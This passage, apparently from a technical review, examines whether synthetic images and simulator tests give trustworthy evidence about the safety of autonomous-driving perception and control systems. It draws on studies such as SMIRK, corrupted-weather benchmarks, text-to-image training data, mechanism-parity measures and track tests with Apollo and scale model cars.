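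A single safe run on the track doesn't confirm a pass in the same way. The car may stop for this dummy but miss one in a darker coat, and the run contains no information about situations outside the test. The developer still needs all four premises to support a claim about risk from the pass.

Cheng and colleagues propose a definition of fidelity that is strong enough for interpreting failed synthetic tests but too weak for interpreting passed ones. They count a synthetic image as faithful for safety purposes if at least one real image with the same description leads to the same safety-relevant output. A failure on a faithful synthetic image therefore means that the system also fails on at least one real image. But a synthetic image that the system handles correctly would count as faithful even if the system handled one matching real image correctly and failed on a thousand others. Cheng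 and colleagues describe the definition as one-sided and say they chose it for simplicity, but they also want the absence of synthetic failures to provide a strong safety guarantee. For that, the system would have to handle nearly all the matching real images correctly, weighted by how often they occur.

*Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) warns that even exhaustive simulation can miss failures caused by physical effects that the simulator doesn't capture. For example, a simulator that doesn't model brake temperature can't reveal that a car's brakes overheat on long descents, however many descents it runs.

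Reproducing a simulated failure in a real scene is more conclusive than trying and not reproducing it. If the failure doesn't recur, it may have been a false alarm, or the real scene may have differed from the simulated one in some detail that mattered. Engineers may need several attempts before they dismiss the simulated failure.

### A complete example: SMIRK

Developers of commercial vehicles rarely show outsiders their full safety cases, so it is hard to see how they handle these premises. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system they trained and tested in a simulator. They also released the software and data.

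When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from colliding with the car, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of what the team calls a safety cage, rejects objects that don't resemble the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone. If the object passes both checks and satisfies a few simple rules, the car brakes at full power.

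The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day, with the sun overhead and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

Borg and colleagues ran the final check of the component on 208,884 simulated images of pedestrians and objects that they had kept out of training. They required the component to identify at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and to miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It identified 94.4% within 80 metres and missed 3.2% within 50 metres. Without the safety cage it would have missed 0.18%, so most of the misses were pedestrians that the cage had wrongly rejected.

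The team then tested the whole braking system. They divided the pedestrian's position, speed, direction and appearance, and the car's speed, into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. From these they chose 25 scenarios that together were meant to cover every pair of ranges. These scenarios could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular conditions are present at once.

SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), which hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. The system still met its requirement, which was to start braking when a collision was imminent. SMIRK also never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in 13 further scenarios.

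Borg and colleagues argue from this and other evidence that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its domain. They also stress that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The two statements are consistent because the system's intended environment is the simulator. There is no reality gap between the test and the intended use, and the generator can produce almost everything the system will ever meet. The team took its list of possible pedestrians from the simulator's object catalogue, not traffic observations or accident statistics.

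The premises would have to be established again for a real country road. The labels would cause the least trouble, since the simulator knows where each pedestrian is. Even so, one label box in the published examples was probably far too large because of a single stray pixel, so a reasonable detection counted as an error.

The system's reaction is much less certain. All simulated pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all other objects share a simplistic spherical one. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results, and they haven't systematically analysed how the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle.

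Test results also appear to depend on the choice of simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) replicated tests of driver-assistance systems in two industrial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, which is the one SMIRK uses. Borg and colleagues cite it for the finding that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators. When that happens, at least one of the results must differ from the real outcome.

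The team only partly considered exposure. Children make up 12.5% of the pedestrians in the data, close to their 12% share of pedestrians killed in Swedish accidents. But the scripts space speeds, angles and distances evenly, regardless of how often each value occurs in real traffic. We therefore can't infer from the 23 scenarios without a collision that SMIRK would avoid 92% of collisions on a road.

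The omissions would be the largest problem. The domain excludes darkness, other vehicles and people lying in the road. Nothing appears in a scene unless a script puts it there, and the moving clouds are almost the only other variation. Borg and colleagues conclude that this particularly limits the non-pedestrian examples. A real road has deer, mailboxes and scarecrows, and SMIRK's tests do not show whether it would brake for them. For the bound, the safety case provides simulated failure rates for the covered cases, but a developer who wanted to use SMIRK on a real road would still have to find p(c), d and p(U).

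### Whether passes should count

Researchers disagree about how much weight a synthetic pass deserves. Some treat it as positive evidence of safety if certain conditions hold. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) considers simulation arguably necessary, provided developers can justify its fidelity, cover enough scenarios and do at least some real-world testing to validate it. Cheng and colleagues also want synthetic passes to count, although they acknowledge fundamental concerns about replacing real miles with virtual ones. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls for moving gradually from simulation back to the real world, improving both the simulator and the system along the way.

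The more sceptical view is that developers should use synthetic cases only to find faults and compare versions. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* comes close to this in practice. It uses simulation to search for failures and then a small amount of data from the real system to predict the failures that the simulation missed. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (2021) supports part of this view. It argues that proving a perception system safer than a human driver by brute-force testing would take an infeasible amount of data, but it accepts empirical evidence for showing that one AI system is safer than another. However, it calls synthetic data a promising candidate for testing safety if a generative model first makes the images more realistic.

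The strength of a pass as evidence depends partly on how likely an unsafe car would be to fail the same test. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends considering whether evidence could disprove a claim as well as confirm it. Suppose 99% of safe cars would pass a set of synthetic tests. A pass multiplies the odds that a car is safe by only 1.1 if 90% of unsafe cars would also pass, but by 9.9 if 10% would. A developer could investigate this by running older software with known real-world defects through the simulator and counting how many the tests catch. This check can't cover kinds of defects that nobody has yet seen on a road.

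A test that catches most known defects provides some evidence when a car passes it, so by this measure the sceptical view is too strict. But a pass can shrink only the first term of the bound. The developer has to justify the other two with real tests, road data or expert judgement.

Comparing two software versions in simulation also depends on the reality gap being about the same for both, so that it cancels out. Suppose the old version fails 3% of the simulated cases and 4% of the real ones. The new version, which engineers trained on scenes from the same generator, fails 1% of the simulated cases but 6% of the real ones. The new version would rank first in simulation, although it is more dangerous on the road.

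## Do perception models react to synthetic images as they do to real ones?

The bound on risk in the previous section contains d, the largest amount by which a system's real failure rate exceeds its simulated one. The cheapest way to learn something about d is to test the perception model, the part of a driving system that turns camera images into a description of the road, without the car. Researchers run the model on synthetic and real pictures and compare its scores. Models that do well on the synthetic pictures often do well on the real ones too. The synthetic and real results agree much less on which individual pictures a given model gets wrong, and a developer who relies on a passed test needs that agreement as well.

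### Artificial and real bad weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the common corruptions, the standard set of artificial image faults, predict performance in real bad weather. It used segmentation models, which, like the network in *A-Eye*, assign every pixel of an image to a class. All the models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of photographs of cities in Germany and neighbouring countries in ordinary weather. The published list of models contains 26 combinations of network designs, from U-Net (2015) to InternImage (2023).

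For the synthetic test, the researchers applied 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images that the models had not trained on. They chose severity level 3 out of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. For the real test, they used ACDC, a collection of street photographs taken at night and in rain, snow and fog.

Each model's score was its *mean intersection over union*. For each class, this measure divides the number of pixels that both the model and the label assign to the class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. It then averages the results over the classes, so a perfect model scores 1.

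Agnihotri and colleagues then calculated the Pearson correlation between the synthetic and real scores across the models. A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and 0 means there is no linear relation. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that two randomly chosen models rank in the same order on both tests (guessing would give 50%). This conversion is not in the paper and assumes that the scores follow a joint bell curve.

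| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59% |

The snow result is the strongest, even though the artificial snow looks different from real snow to people. The fog result is weak, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to synthetic fog not reproducing how real air distorts a scene. The fog correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.65 if we treat the 26 combinations as independent. The poor match between brightness and night is less surprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes a picture lighter.

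Each model's worst score across the 15 corruptions correlated slightly better with its performance on ACDC than its average score did. Other ways of scoring gave similar results, with correlations between 0.782 and 0.858 for the average accuracy per class and between 0.688 and 0.767 for the share of correct pixels.

### What a correlation across models can support

The formula for the correlation shows what it leaves out. If xᵢ is the synthetic score of model i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

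r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The formula subtracts the average from each set of scores, so any shortfall that all the models share disappears. Suppose three models score 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 on synthetic fog and 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 on real fog (invented numbers). The correlation is 1, and a developer who used the synthetic test to pick the best model for real fog would choose correctly, but would overestimate its score by 0.20 if they expected it to score 0.70 there too. A high correlation therefore doesn't limit the size of d.

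Agnihotri and colleagues are not quite consistent about what their results show. In the caption of their main plot, they limit the conclusion to "relative analysis", which means comparing models with each other. In the text, they go further and conclude that researchers don't need to photograph bad weather. Their numbers support the more limited conclusion in the caption.

Even the ranking may be less informative to a developer than it appears. The models span eight years of research, and a better network is likely to do better on almost any image, whether clear, foggy or badly compressed. That alone could produce a high correlation, even if the corruptions had little in common with real weather. The table gives some reason to suspect this. Scores on artificial frost, which is a picture of frost laid over the image, predict performance in real fog better than scores on artificial fog do.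 The average over all 15 corruptions also does well, although it includes faults such as pixelation and JPEG compression that have little to do with the weather.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two modern models that both score 0.80 on clear images, but in synthetic fog the first drops to 0.70 and the second to 0.60. The developer wants to know whether the first model will also lose less in real fog. The published correlations don't show this, because none of them compares models that perform equally well on clear images. A study that controlled for general quality could find that robustness on synthetic images predicts little about robustness on real ones, without contradicting the 0.759 correlation.

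Nor does a correlation measured on models that never trained on the corruptions apply to a model that did.

The experiment also can't show whether a model fails on the same scenes in both tests, because the corrupted images come from Cityscapes and the bad-weather photographs come from ACDC, which show different streets. A model could get the same score on both tests while missing pedestrians in one and kerbs in the other.

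### When a generative model makes the whole picture

A text-to-image model generates the whole picture from a prompt, so its images can differ from real photographs in more ways than a corrupted photograph can, which keeps most of the original.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested 13 text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 pictures for each of 200 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained image classifiers on the generated pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was just the class name, accuracy on real photographs was lower with newer models, even though newer models follow prompts better.

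Another experiment tested object detectors, which have to locate an object as well as name it. Their average precision, which measures how well they find objects without adding false ones, fell steeply.

| Source of the training images | Average precision (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 20.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 11.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | 11.0 |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 6.5 |
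| Qwen-Image (2025) | 3.1 |

These experiments concern training, but the researchers also ran the reverse comparison, which is closer to a safety test. They trained a classifier on real photographs and tested it on generated ones. It did comparatively well, and the newer the generator, the better it did. A test set that is easier than reality produces false confidence, so this result doesn't show that the generated pictures are a good substitute for photographs.

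Adamkiewicz and colleagues explain the asymmetry with two measurements based on the neighbourhood of each real image, meaning the images most similar to it according to a separate network. *Density* counts how many generated images fall into these neighbourhoods, and *coverage* is the share of real images with at least one generated image in their neighbourhood. Many of the generators that produced the worst training data had high density and low coverage. Their images clustered around a few typical, attractive views and left out much of the variety in real photographs.

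Low coverage is a problem for a safety test because corner cases are by definition unusual. A tester who asks a generator for a thousand pictures of a pedestrian in fog may get nearly the same pedestrian each time, upright and in the middle of the frame. Such repetition would make the simulated failure rate too low, but expecting it in street scenes is an extrapolation, since the classifier experiments don't include them.

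Detailed prompts raised both coverage and accuracy on real photographs. The researchers had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences, then used the descriptions as prompts. They point out that this is usually impractical because it requires the real photographs. The method is therefore impractical for developers who generate corner cases because they lack real ones.

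The prompts also did little to improve fine detail. The researchers trained one set of classifiers on depth maps, which show only shapes and distances, and another set that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which show texture but no overall structure. The gap between generated and real training data was much smaller for the depth maps than for the patches.

Part of the loss occurs even when the picture's content is correct. Many generators work on a compressed version of an image and expand it at the end. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the compression and expansion stages of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without generating anything new, and trained classifiers on the result. Accuracy on untouched photographs fell only from 73.0% to 70.5%, but when the classifiers used only the images' fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. A person would probably not notice the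 missing detail, but a network may rely on it.

### The worst case and the usual case

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, asked how misleading a good synthetic result can be. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a model caption each one, and used the captions as prompts for four recent generators. Three generators reproduced the full set and the fourth reproduced 1,000 images, for a total of 32,200 generated pictures.

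They then built a deliberately bad classifier by training it on generated pictures with correct labels and real photographs with swapped labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated pictures and as high as 99.25% on real ones, so tests on generated pictures alone could not have exposed the problem.

Swapping labels works only if a network can tell real pictures from generated ones. Otherwise, the correct and swapped labels would contradict each other during training. In a direct test, a network separated the two with almost perfect accuracy, although many of the generated pictures look photorealistic.

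Their theory explains precisely why generating more images can't reveal what the generator leaves out. A classifier that is wrong only on images the generator never produces gives the same answers on every synthetic image as a classifier that is always right. This holds even if the real and generated images are extremely close on average, because the two sets can be close without overlapping.

Odunlami and colleagues also show what additional assumption would restore a guarantee. Let f(x) be the classifier's score for image x, positive for one class and negative for the other, and let f\*(x) be the ideal score. Suppose that f can change by at most L per unit of distance between images, and f\* by at most L\*. If the classifier gives the ideal answer on a synthetic image x, it must also give the ideal answer on every image closer to x than

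r(x) = min(|f(x)| / L, |f\*(x)| / L\*).

For example, if the classifier's score is 4 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, its answer can't flip within a distance of 2. The same reasoning applies to the true answer. It follows that

error on real images − lowest possible error ≤ share of real images outside every such radius.

The right-hand side plays a role similar to p(U), the share of omitted situations in the bound on risk. The guarantee is hard to use in practice because L\* describes how quickly the ground truth changes from one image to another, and in a street scene a few pixels can distinguish a pedestrian's leg from a signpost.

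The researchers stress that normal training would almost certainly never produce their bad classifier. To see what normal training produces, they trained 90 networks from 14 design families on generated pictures and tested each one on both generated and real pictures. The two error rates were strongly related for every generator, most strongly for Qwen-Image (r² = 0.92). The researchers conclude that synthetic error at least indicates the direction of real error, but they call synthetic test error "an unreliable proxy" and recommend rigorous validation on real data.

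Qwen-Image also generated the pictures that produced the worst object detector in the experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues. The two results are compatible, because the tasks differed and Odunlami and colleagues prompted with captions of real photographs instead of class names. More importantly, one result concerns how the models rank and the other how well they perform. Ninety networks can rank in the same order on generated and real pictures even if all of them do much worse on the real ones.

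A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that chance can greatly affect how well a model trained on synthetic data performs on real data. The researchers trained simple networks on points in a plane and moved the synthetic training points away from the real ones in small steps. At one distance, training runs that differed only in their random element ranged from the lowest possible error on the real points to no better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a developer could not tell from success on the synthetic points which outcome they would get.

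These 90 networks were also trained only on synthetic images. Perception models in cars have usually been trained on many real photographs, so a correlation among these networks may not hold for car models.

### The same street, photographed and generated

To find out whether a model fails on the same scenes in real and synthetic images, researchers need a real and a synthetic image of each scene. Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing*, made such pairs from Cityscapes photographs, each of which comes with a label map that gives the object class of every pixel. They fed 500 of these maps into a generative model trained to turn label maps into street scenes. Each generated image therefore had the same layout and the same correct labels as the original photograph.

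They ran one segmentation model on both versions and calculated its score for each image. Across the 500 pairs, the correlation between the real and synthetic scores was 0.403. The generator works best on smooth video, so they repeated the experiment with 15,000 consecutive frames, using label maps produced by another network. The correlation rose to 0.457.

These figures are not comparable with the 0.759 for artificial weather, because that figure correlates average scores across models, while the 0.403 correlates one model's scores across images. Squaring the 0.403 shows that the synthetic scores account for about 16% of the variation in the real ones. A developer who wants to know whether a model that passed a particular synthetic scene would also pass it in reality needs the image-level figure, which is much lower.

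The correlation was stronger for cars and people, at about 0.7, which Rosenzweig and colleagues call surprisingly strong. This is encouraging because these classes matter most for safety. But part of the correlation may come from the layout that the real and synthetic images share. A distant pedestrian who takes up only a few pixels is hard to outline in any image, so the score would drop in both versions even if the generator drew pedestrians badly.

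The researchers also examined the model's mistakes, because two images can have the same score but contain different errors. They described each region the model marked in an image with 35 measurements, such as its size, the shape of its boundary and the model's uncertainty along the edge. They then trained a simple program to predict from these measurements whether the region came from a real or a synthetic image. It was right most of the time, and did better on average when restricted to regions the model had got completely wrong. So the model's mistakes on synthetic images differ in kind from its mistakes on real ones, even where the scores agree.

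The method is meant to produce images of scenes that nobody has photographed. Once the pairs have shown that results transfer, an engineer can build a new scene in a simulator, keep only its label map, and use the same generative model to turn that map into an image. Rosenzweig and colleagues argue that this avoids most of the reality gap, because simulated label maps are far more similar to real ones than simulated images are to photographs.

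The argument is convincing for ordinary streets but weaker for corner cases, because the generative model was also trained on label maps of ordinary streets. The paper's example of a scene an engineer might want is a child jumping into the street. If the training data contained nothing like it, the pairs are little evidence of how well the generator would draw it.

The researchers tried the extension on 100 random video scenes from the CARLA simulator. The segmentation model scored 0.196 on them, about 0.07 less than on the synthetic Cityscapes images. The researchers suggest that some scenes may contain situations the model can't handle. But these scenes have no real counterparts to compare against, so the lower score may equally be due to poorly generated images. In one of the published examples, the generator added an artefact that looks almost like a stop sign.

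### Rendered scenes and driving models

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared real and rendered scenes using VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images rather than only labelling pixels as a segmentation model does. They trained VAD on real scenes from Waymo's public dataset and tested it on 60 other scenes, which they had also rebuilt in a simulator. The simulator represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs that can be rendered quickly from different viewpoints.

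In one comparison, the real car's recorded motion was kept and only the camera images were replaced. The new images showed the same street from the same position, with digital cars in place of the recorded ones. VAD's average precision in detecting cars was 44.1 on the real images. It fell to 38.4 with computer-designed cars that cast no shadows, and to 39.6 with cars modelled on real vehicles and rendered with shadows. The cars and the shadows were changed together, so we can't tell which helped.

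Ge and colleagues describe the decline as minor and attribute it mainly to detections of cars that weren't there, which they consider less critical than missed cars. That ranking is reasonable, since a missed car can cause a crash, while a false detection tends to cause a false alarm. However, average precision is calculated over the whole set of images, so it doesn't show whether VAD missed the same cars in both versions.

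In another comparison, the simulator also controlled the traffic and the car's motion. The measure was the distance between VAD's planned position and the position in a reference drive. The reference was the recorded drive for real data and the simulated drive for all other data.

| Data | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.39 m | 0.94 m | 1.72 m |
| Simulated, standard motion model | 0.47 m | 1.24 m | 2.43 m |
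| Simulated, motion model fitted to real measurements | 0.38 m | 1.04 m | 2.06 m |

After three seconds, the distance was 41% larger than with real data when using the standard motion model, and 20% larger when using the fitted one. The improvement came from two parameters in the equations for the car's movement, not from better rendering. A team that judged its simulator only by its images would have missed this part of the gap.

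The gap also grew with time. After one second, the fitted simulation and the real data were practically the same, so a developer who checked only the first second would have missed the gap. These results are again averages for a single driving model, and the simulated traffic was not a copy of the recorded traffic.

### The same answer for different reasons

*Mechanism parity* means that a model relies on the same parts of the scene in matched real and synthetic images. A model can lack it even when its outputs agree. For example, it may mark the lane correctly in both a photograph and its synthetic copy, but use the painted lines in the photograph and the edge of a wall in the copy. The copy would then be a poor guide to how the model performs on a road without a wall.

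Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, measured it in three steps.

1. A program searches for a small change to the image that moves the model's output towards a chosen target, such as a higher average probability of lane markings. It penalises large and patchy changes.
2. The program records how much it changed each pixel. The pixels it had to change most are the decisive ones for this model and this image.
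3. It repeats the search on the synthetic copy and compares the two maps.

Comparing the maps directly, as the average squared difference over a coarse grid, gives a measure that the group calls *decisive-feature fidelity*. Despite the name, a lower value means a better match. The drawback is that engineers can't easily act on a difference between two heat maps. *C-DFF* therefore uses a separate network to label the parts of the scene and calculates the average change for each class k:

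cₖ = (total change in grid cells of class k) / (number of grid cells of class k).

The difference in cₖ between the synthetic image and the real one shows whether the model relies on buildings, for example, more or less in simulation.

The researchers applied this to 2,126 pairs of frames from KITTI, a set of real drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates those drives in a simulator with the same camera path. They tested a steering model, a model that marks the drivable area and a model that marks lane lines. All three relied less on buildings in the synthetic images than in the real ones. The lane-line model relied more on walls and sky, which should have nothing to do with lane markings. The steering model relied more on terrain, walls and sky and less on traffic signs and trucks.

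The results for the steering model deserve less trust than the others. In a check on 50 synthetic images, its search typically stopped 0.40 away from the target, and the paper's yardstick for convergence is 0.08. The searches for the two marking models ended within 0.01 of their targets. A map from a search that didn't reach its target may not show what was decisive.

Safaei and colleagues also propose a pass threshold, set so that 90% or 95% of the pairs in a calibration set fall below it. The threshold can reveal when a new set of scenes is worse than the calibration set, but it can't show that the match is good enough, because that share of the calibration pairs would pass even if the model relied on the wrong things in all of them. The paper therefore describes the thresholds as summaries, not safety guarantees.

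*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper by the same group, tests whether the simpler measures are enough. The researchers trained ten diffusion-based generators to produce copies of KITTI scenes and scored them on how closely the copies resembled the photographs, how closely the outputs of the three driving models agreed, and how closely the decisive parts matched. Resemblance and output agreement were at most weakly and inconsistently related to the match in decisive parts, so a generator that scored best on either one did not reliably preserve what the models relied on.

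A weak relation could also mean that the new measure is mostly noise. To test this, the researchers constructed a case in which they knew what the model was relying on. The measure detected the planted difference, which output agreement missed, but this result doesn't show how often such differences occur in ordinary use. The researchers also tried to use the measure to improve a generator and found no advantage on this benchmark.

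If a car brakes for both the synthetic pedestrian and the real one, it doesn't matter for the safety of that pair which pixels were responsible, because the real image already settles the matter. The measure becomes useful when the developer wants to extend the result to scenes without a real counterpart. A model that used the pedestrian's outline in both images gives more reason to expect a correct reaction in the next scene than a model that used the outline in one and the sky in the other. This remains only an expectation until the developer has evidence that a closer match in decisive parts goes with better transfer to new scenes. The longer paper presents the framework as a diagnostic tool, not as a standalone safety certificate.

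### Scenes that nobody has photographed

All these comparisons need real images, and researchers have used those available. ACDC covers night, rain, snow and fog, which photographers can capture by waiting for them. Cityscapes and KITTI show ordinary drives. Ge and colleagues note that their Waymo validation scenes consist mainly of normal driving, such as cruising straight ahead with little interaction. Their simulator could not yet add pedestrians or cyclists, so it couldn't have produced the pedestrian behind the van.

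Evidence on transfer is thinnest for the rarest cases, the ones developers most want to simulate, because measuring transfer requires real images of the same situation. A team with enough real images to measure transfer could use them to test the system directly.

A developer can't safely assume that the gap is no larger for rare cases than for common ones, because it varied even between snow and fog, which are both common enough to photograph. Rankings of models on artificially corrupted images matched their rankings on real photographs well for snow, but only slightly better than chance for fog. Nobody could have known about this difference without the real photographs, since the artificial snow didn't look especially realistic either. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van in fog, the developer would have to stage the scene or guess which of the two results applies.

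## Do failures found in simulation occur on physical vehicles?

Several research teams have run the same tests in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. Many of the failures in simulation also occurred on the vehicle. But vehicles also failed tests they had passed in simulation, and for one driving system, simulation overstated the danger in one scene and understated it in another. Most of the experiments used model cars or only a few runs, so the reported rates are rough.

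### A full-size car and a pedestrian dummy

Among these experiments, only the track test by Fremont and colleagues had a full-size car drive itself. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running a 2019 version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. From the 1,294 simulated encounters with the hesitating pedestrian, the researchers picked seven to repeat on the track:

- two unsafe cases (F1 and F2)
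- three marginal cases (M1 to M3), which were safe in simulation but had timings close to those of unsafe cases
- two robustly safe cases (S1 and S2), whose neighbours were also safe

They ran each case two to five times, for a total of 23 runs. The table gives the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian. A distance below 2.5 metres counts as unsafe.

| Case | Distance in simulation | Distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
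|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the cases that passed were safe in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If we treat the runs as independent, the exact 95% confidence intervals are 24% to 91% for the failures and 68% to 99.8% for the passes. The simulator's passes could therefore be wrong anywhere from less than 1% to nearly a third of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 23 runs repeat only seven cases at one intersection.

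M3 was the only case with a misleading pass in simulation. The simulated car kept 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, the second-largest distance of the seven cases, but in one track run the car came within 1.94 metres. Small changes to the pedestrian's timing had produced failures, which was a better warning than the distance and the reason the researchers had classed the case as marginal.

Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings from the six unsafe track runs to look for causes. In four of them, the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the last, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The only collision happened in that run, when the car braked, inched forward several times while the pedestrian dummy stood in the road, and hit it. The published causes cover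 only the track runs, so a case that failed both in simulation and on the track may have failed for different reasons, and fixing the simulated failure might not fix the real one.

Part of the mismatch arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so the timing on the track differed slightly from the plan. To remove this difference, the researchers simulated four track runs again using their actual timing, five times each with identical settings. They compared the paths with the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in space or time. For example, the distance between two paths is 1 if they differ by 1 metre at a single point or by a constant delay of 1 second.

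The simulated paths were 5 to 11 units from the real ones on average. The five simulations of each run also differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7 units. The simulator is deterministic, so this variation must have come from Apollo or from the connection between the two programs. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulation could find failures worth testing on the track but was not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the car. The variation also makes the simulated verdicts less certain, since each came from a single run and a rerun might have given a different one.

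### A model car with corrupted camera images

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran far more tests by using a much smaller car. They drove a 1:16-scale electric car around an 11-metre indoor track and its digital twin around a simulated copy. The track had no traffic or obstacles, so the car only had to stay on it. They tested three neural networks, each of which steered the car using its camera images.

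The researchers altered the images while the car was moving, using 19 common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, at five levels each. They also used an *adversarial attack*, in which a program computes a faint pattern in advance and adds it to every image to push the steering to one side. Each network drove one lap per setting in each world, which gave 642 laps, or 321 matched pairs.

Each lap received a severity score. A clean lap scored 0, a lap on which the car left the track but recovered scored 2 to 6, and one on which it left and did not recover scored 11 to 15. Within each range, earlier failures scored higher.

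| Alteration | Same severity | Worse on the physical car | Worse in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruptions (285 pairs) | 165 (58%) | 76 (27%) | 44 (15%) |
| Adversarial attacks (36 pairs) | 20 (56%) | 0 | 16 (44%) |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that corruptions cause more failures, and worse ones, on the physical car than in simulation. The number of failures differs only slightly, as their counts add up to 197 failed laps in simulation and 206 on the physical car, out of 285 each. Severity differs more clearly. The car left the track for good on 152 simulated laps and 191 physical ones, because the simulated car recovered more often.

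A developer who relies on simulated passes needs to know how often the physical car fails in the same settings. Stocco and colleagues list 86 settings in which the simulated car completed its lap without a failure. The physical car failed in 25 of these (29%), and in 21 of the 25 it left the track for good. This rate isn't comparable with the rate of one in 15 from Fremont's track, because the tasks differ and the corruptions were meant to be hard. But it shows that simulation can often give false confidence, even when engineers have built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the camera settings.

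By contrast, simulation overstated the danger of the attacks, but only for two of the three networks. One of these, Chauffeur, failed under 8 of 12 simulated attacks and none of the physical ones. The third network, DAVE-2, left the track for good in the first part of the lap under every attack, both simulated and physical, so its scores could not differ. The researchers suggest that attacks are less effective on real images because these are noisy and variable, while the simulator's clean images have more predictable pixel values.

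The researchers trained each network twice, once on laps driven in the simulator and once on laps driven with the physical car, so every comparison is between different versions of the software. Some of the mismatches may therefore come from the training. The attack patterns probably differed too, since the program learns them from the training images of the network it attacks. With one lap per setting, the experiment also can't separate differences between simulated and physical driving from ordinary variation between runs.

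Before altering any images, the researchers also had each network drive 50 normal laps in the simulator and 50 with the physical car. The steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two, but the car's position on the track differed. A small steering error moves the car, which changes the next image and so the next command. If the researchers had compared only the steering commands, they would have concluded that the driving transferred. The image-only comparisons of perception models have the same limitation, because the model's output doesn't affect its next input.

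Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat physically. They had the network process each image many times with random parts of the network switched off, and used the spread of its steering predictions as a measure of uncertainty. A team that repeated only the passes with above-median uncertainty would run 42 of the 86 physical tests and find 21 of the 25 failures. The researchers report the four missed failures as 5% of all 86 cases. For a safety claim, the more relevant share is 9%, or four of the 44 tests the team would skip. In all four, the car left the track for good. The method helps a team choose which tests to run on the track, but it doesn't make the remaining passes trustworthy.

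### One car in four setups

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) avoided the training problem by running the same software in every setup. It used a model car of the same type, with a camera and a depth sensor, and compared physical driving with software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests.

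The researchers tested two driving systems. The *end-to-end* system is one network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. They trained it on 50 laps with the physical car. The *modular* system finds obstacles with the depth sensor, plans a path around them and follows it.

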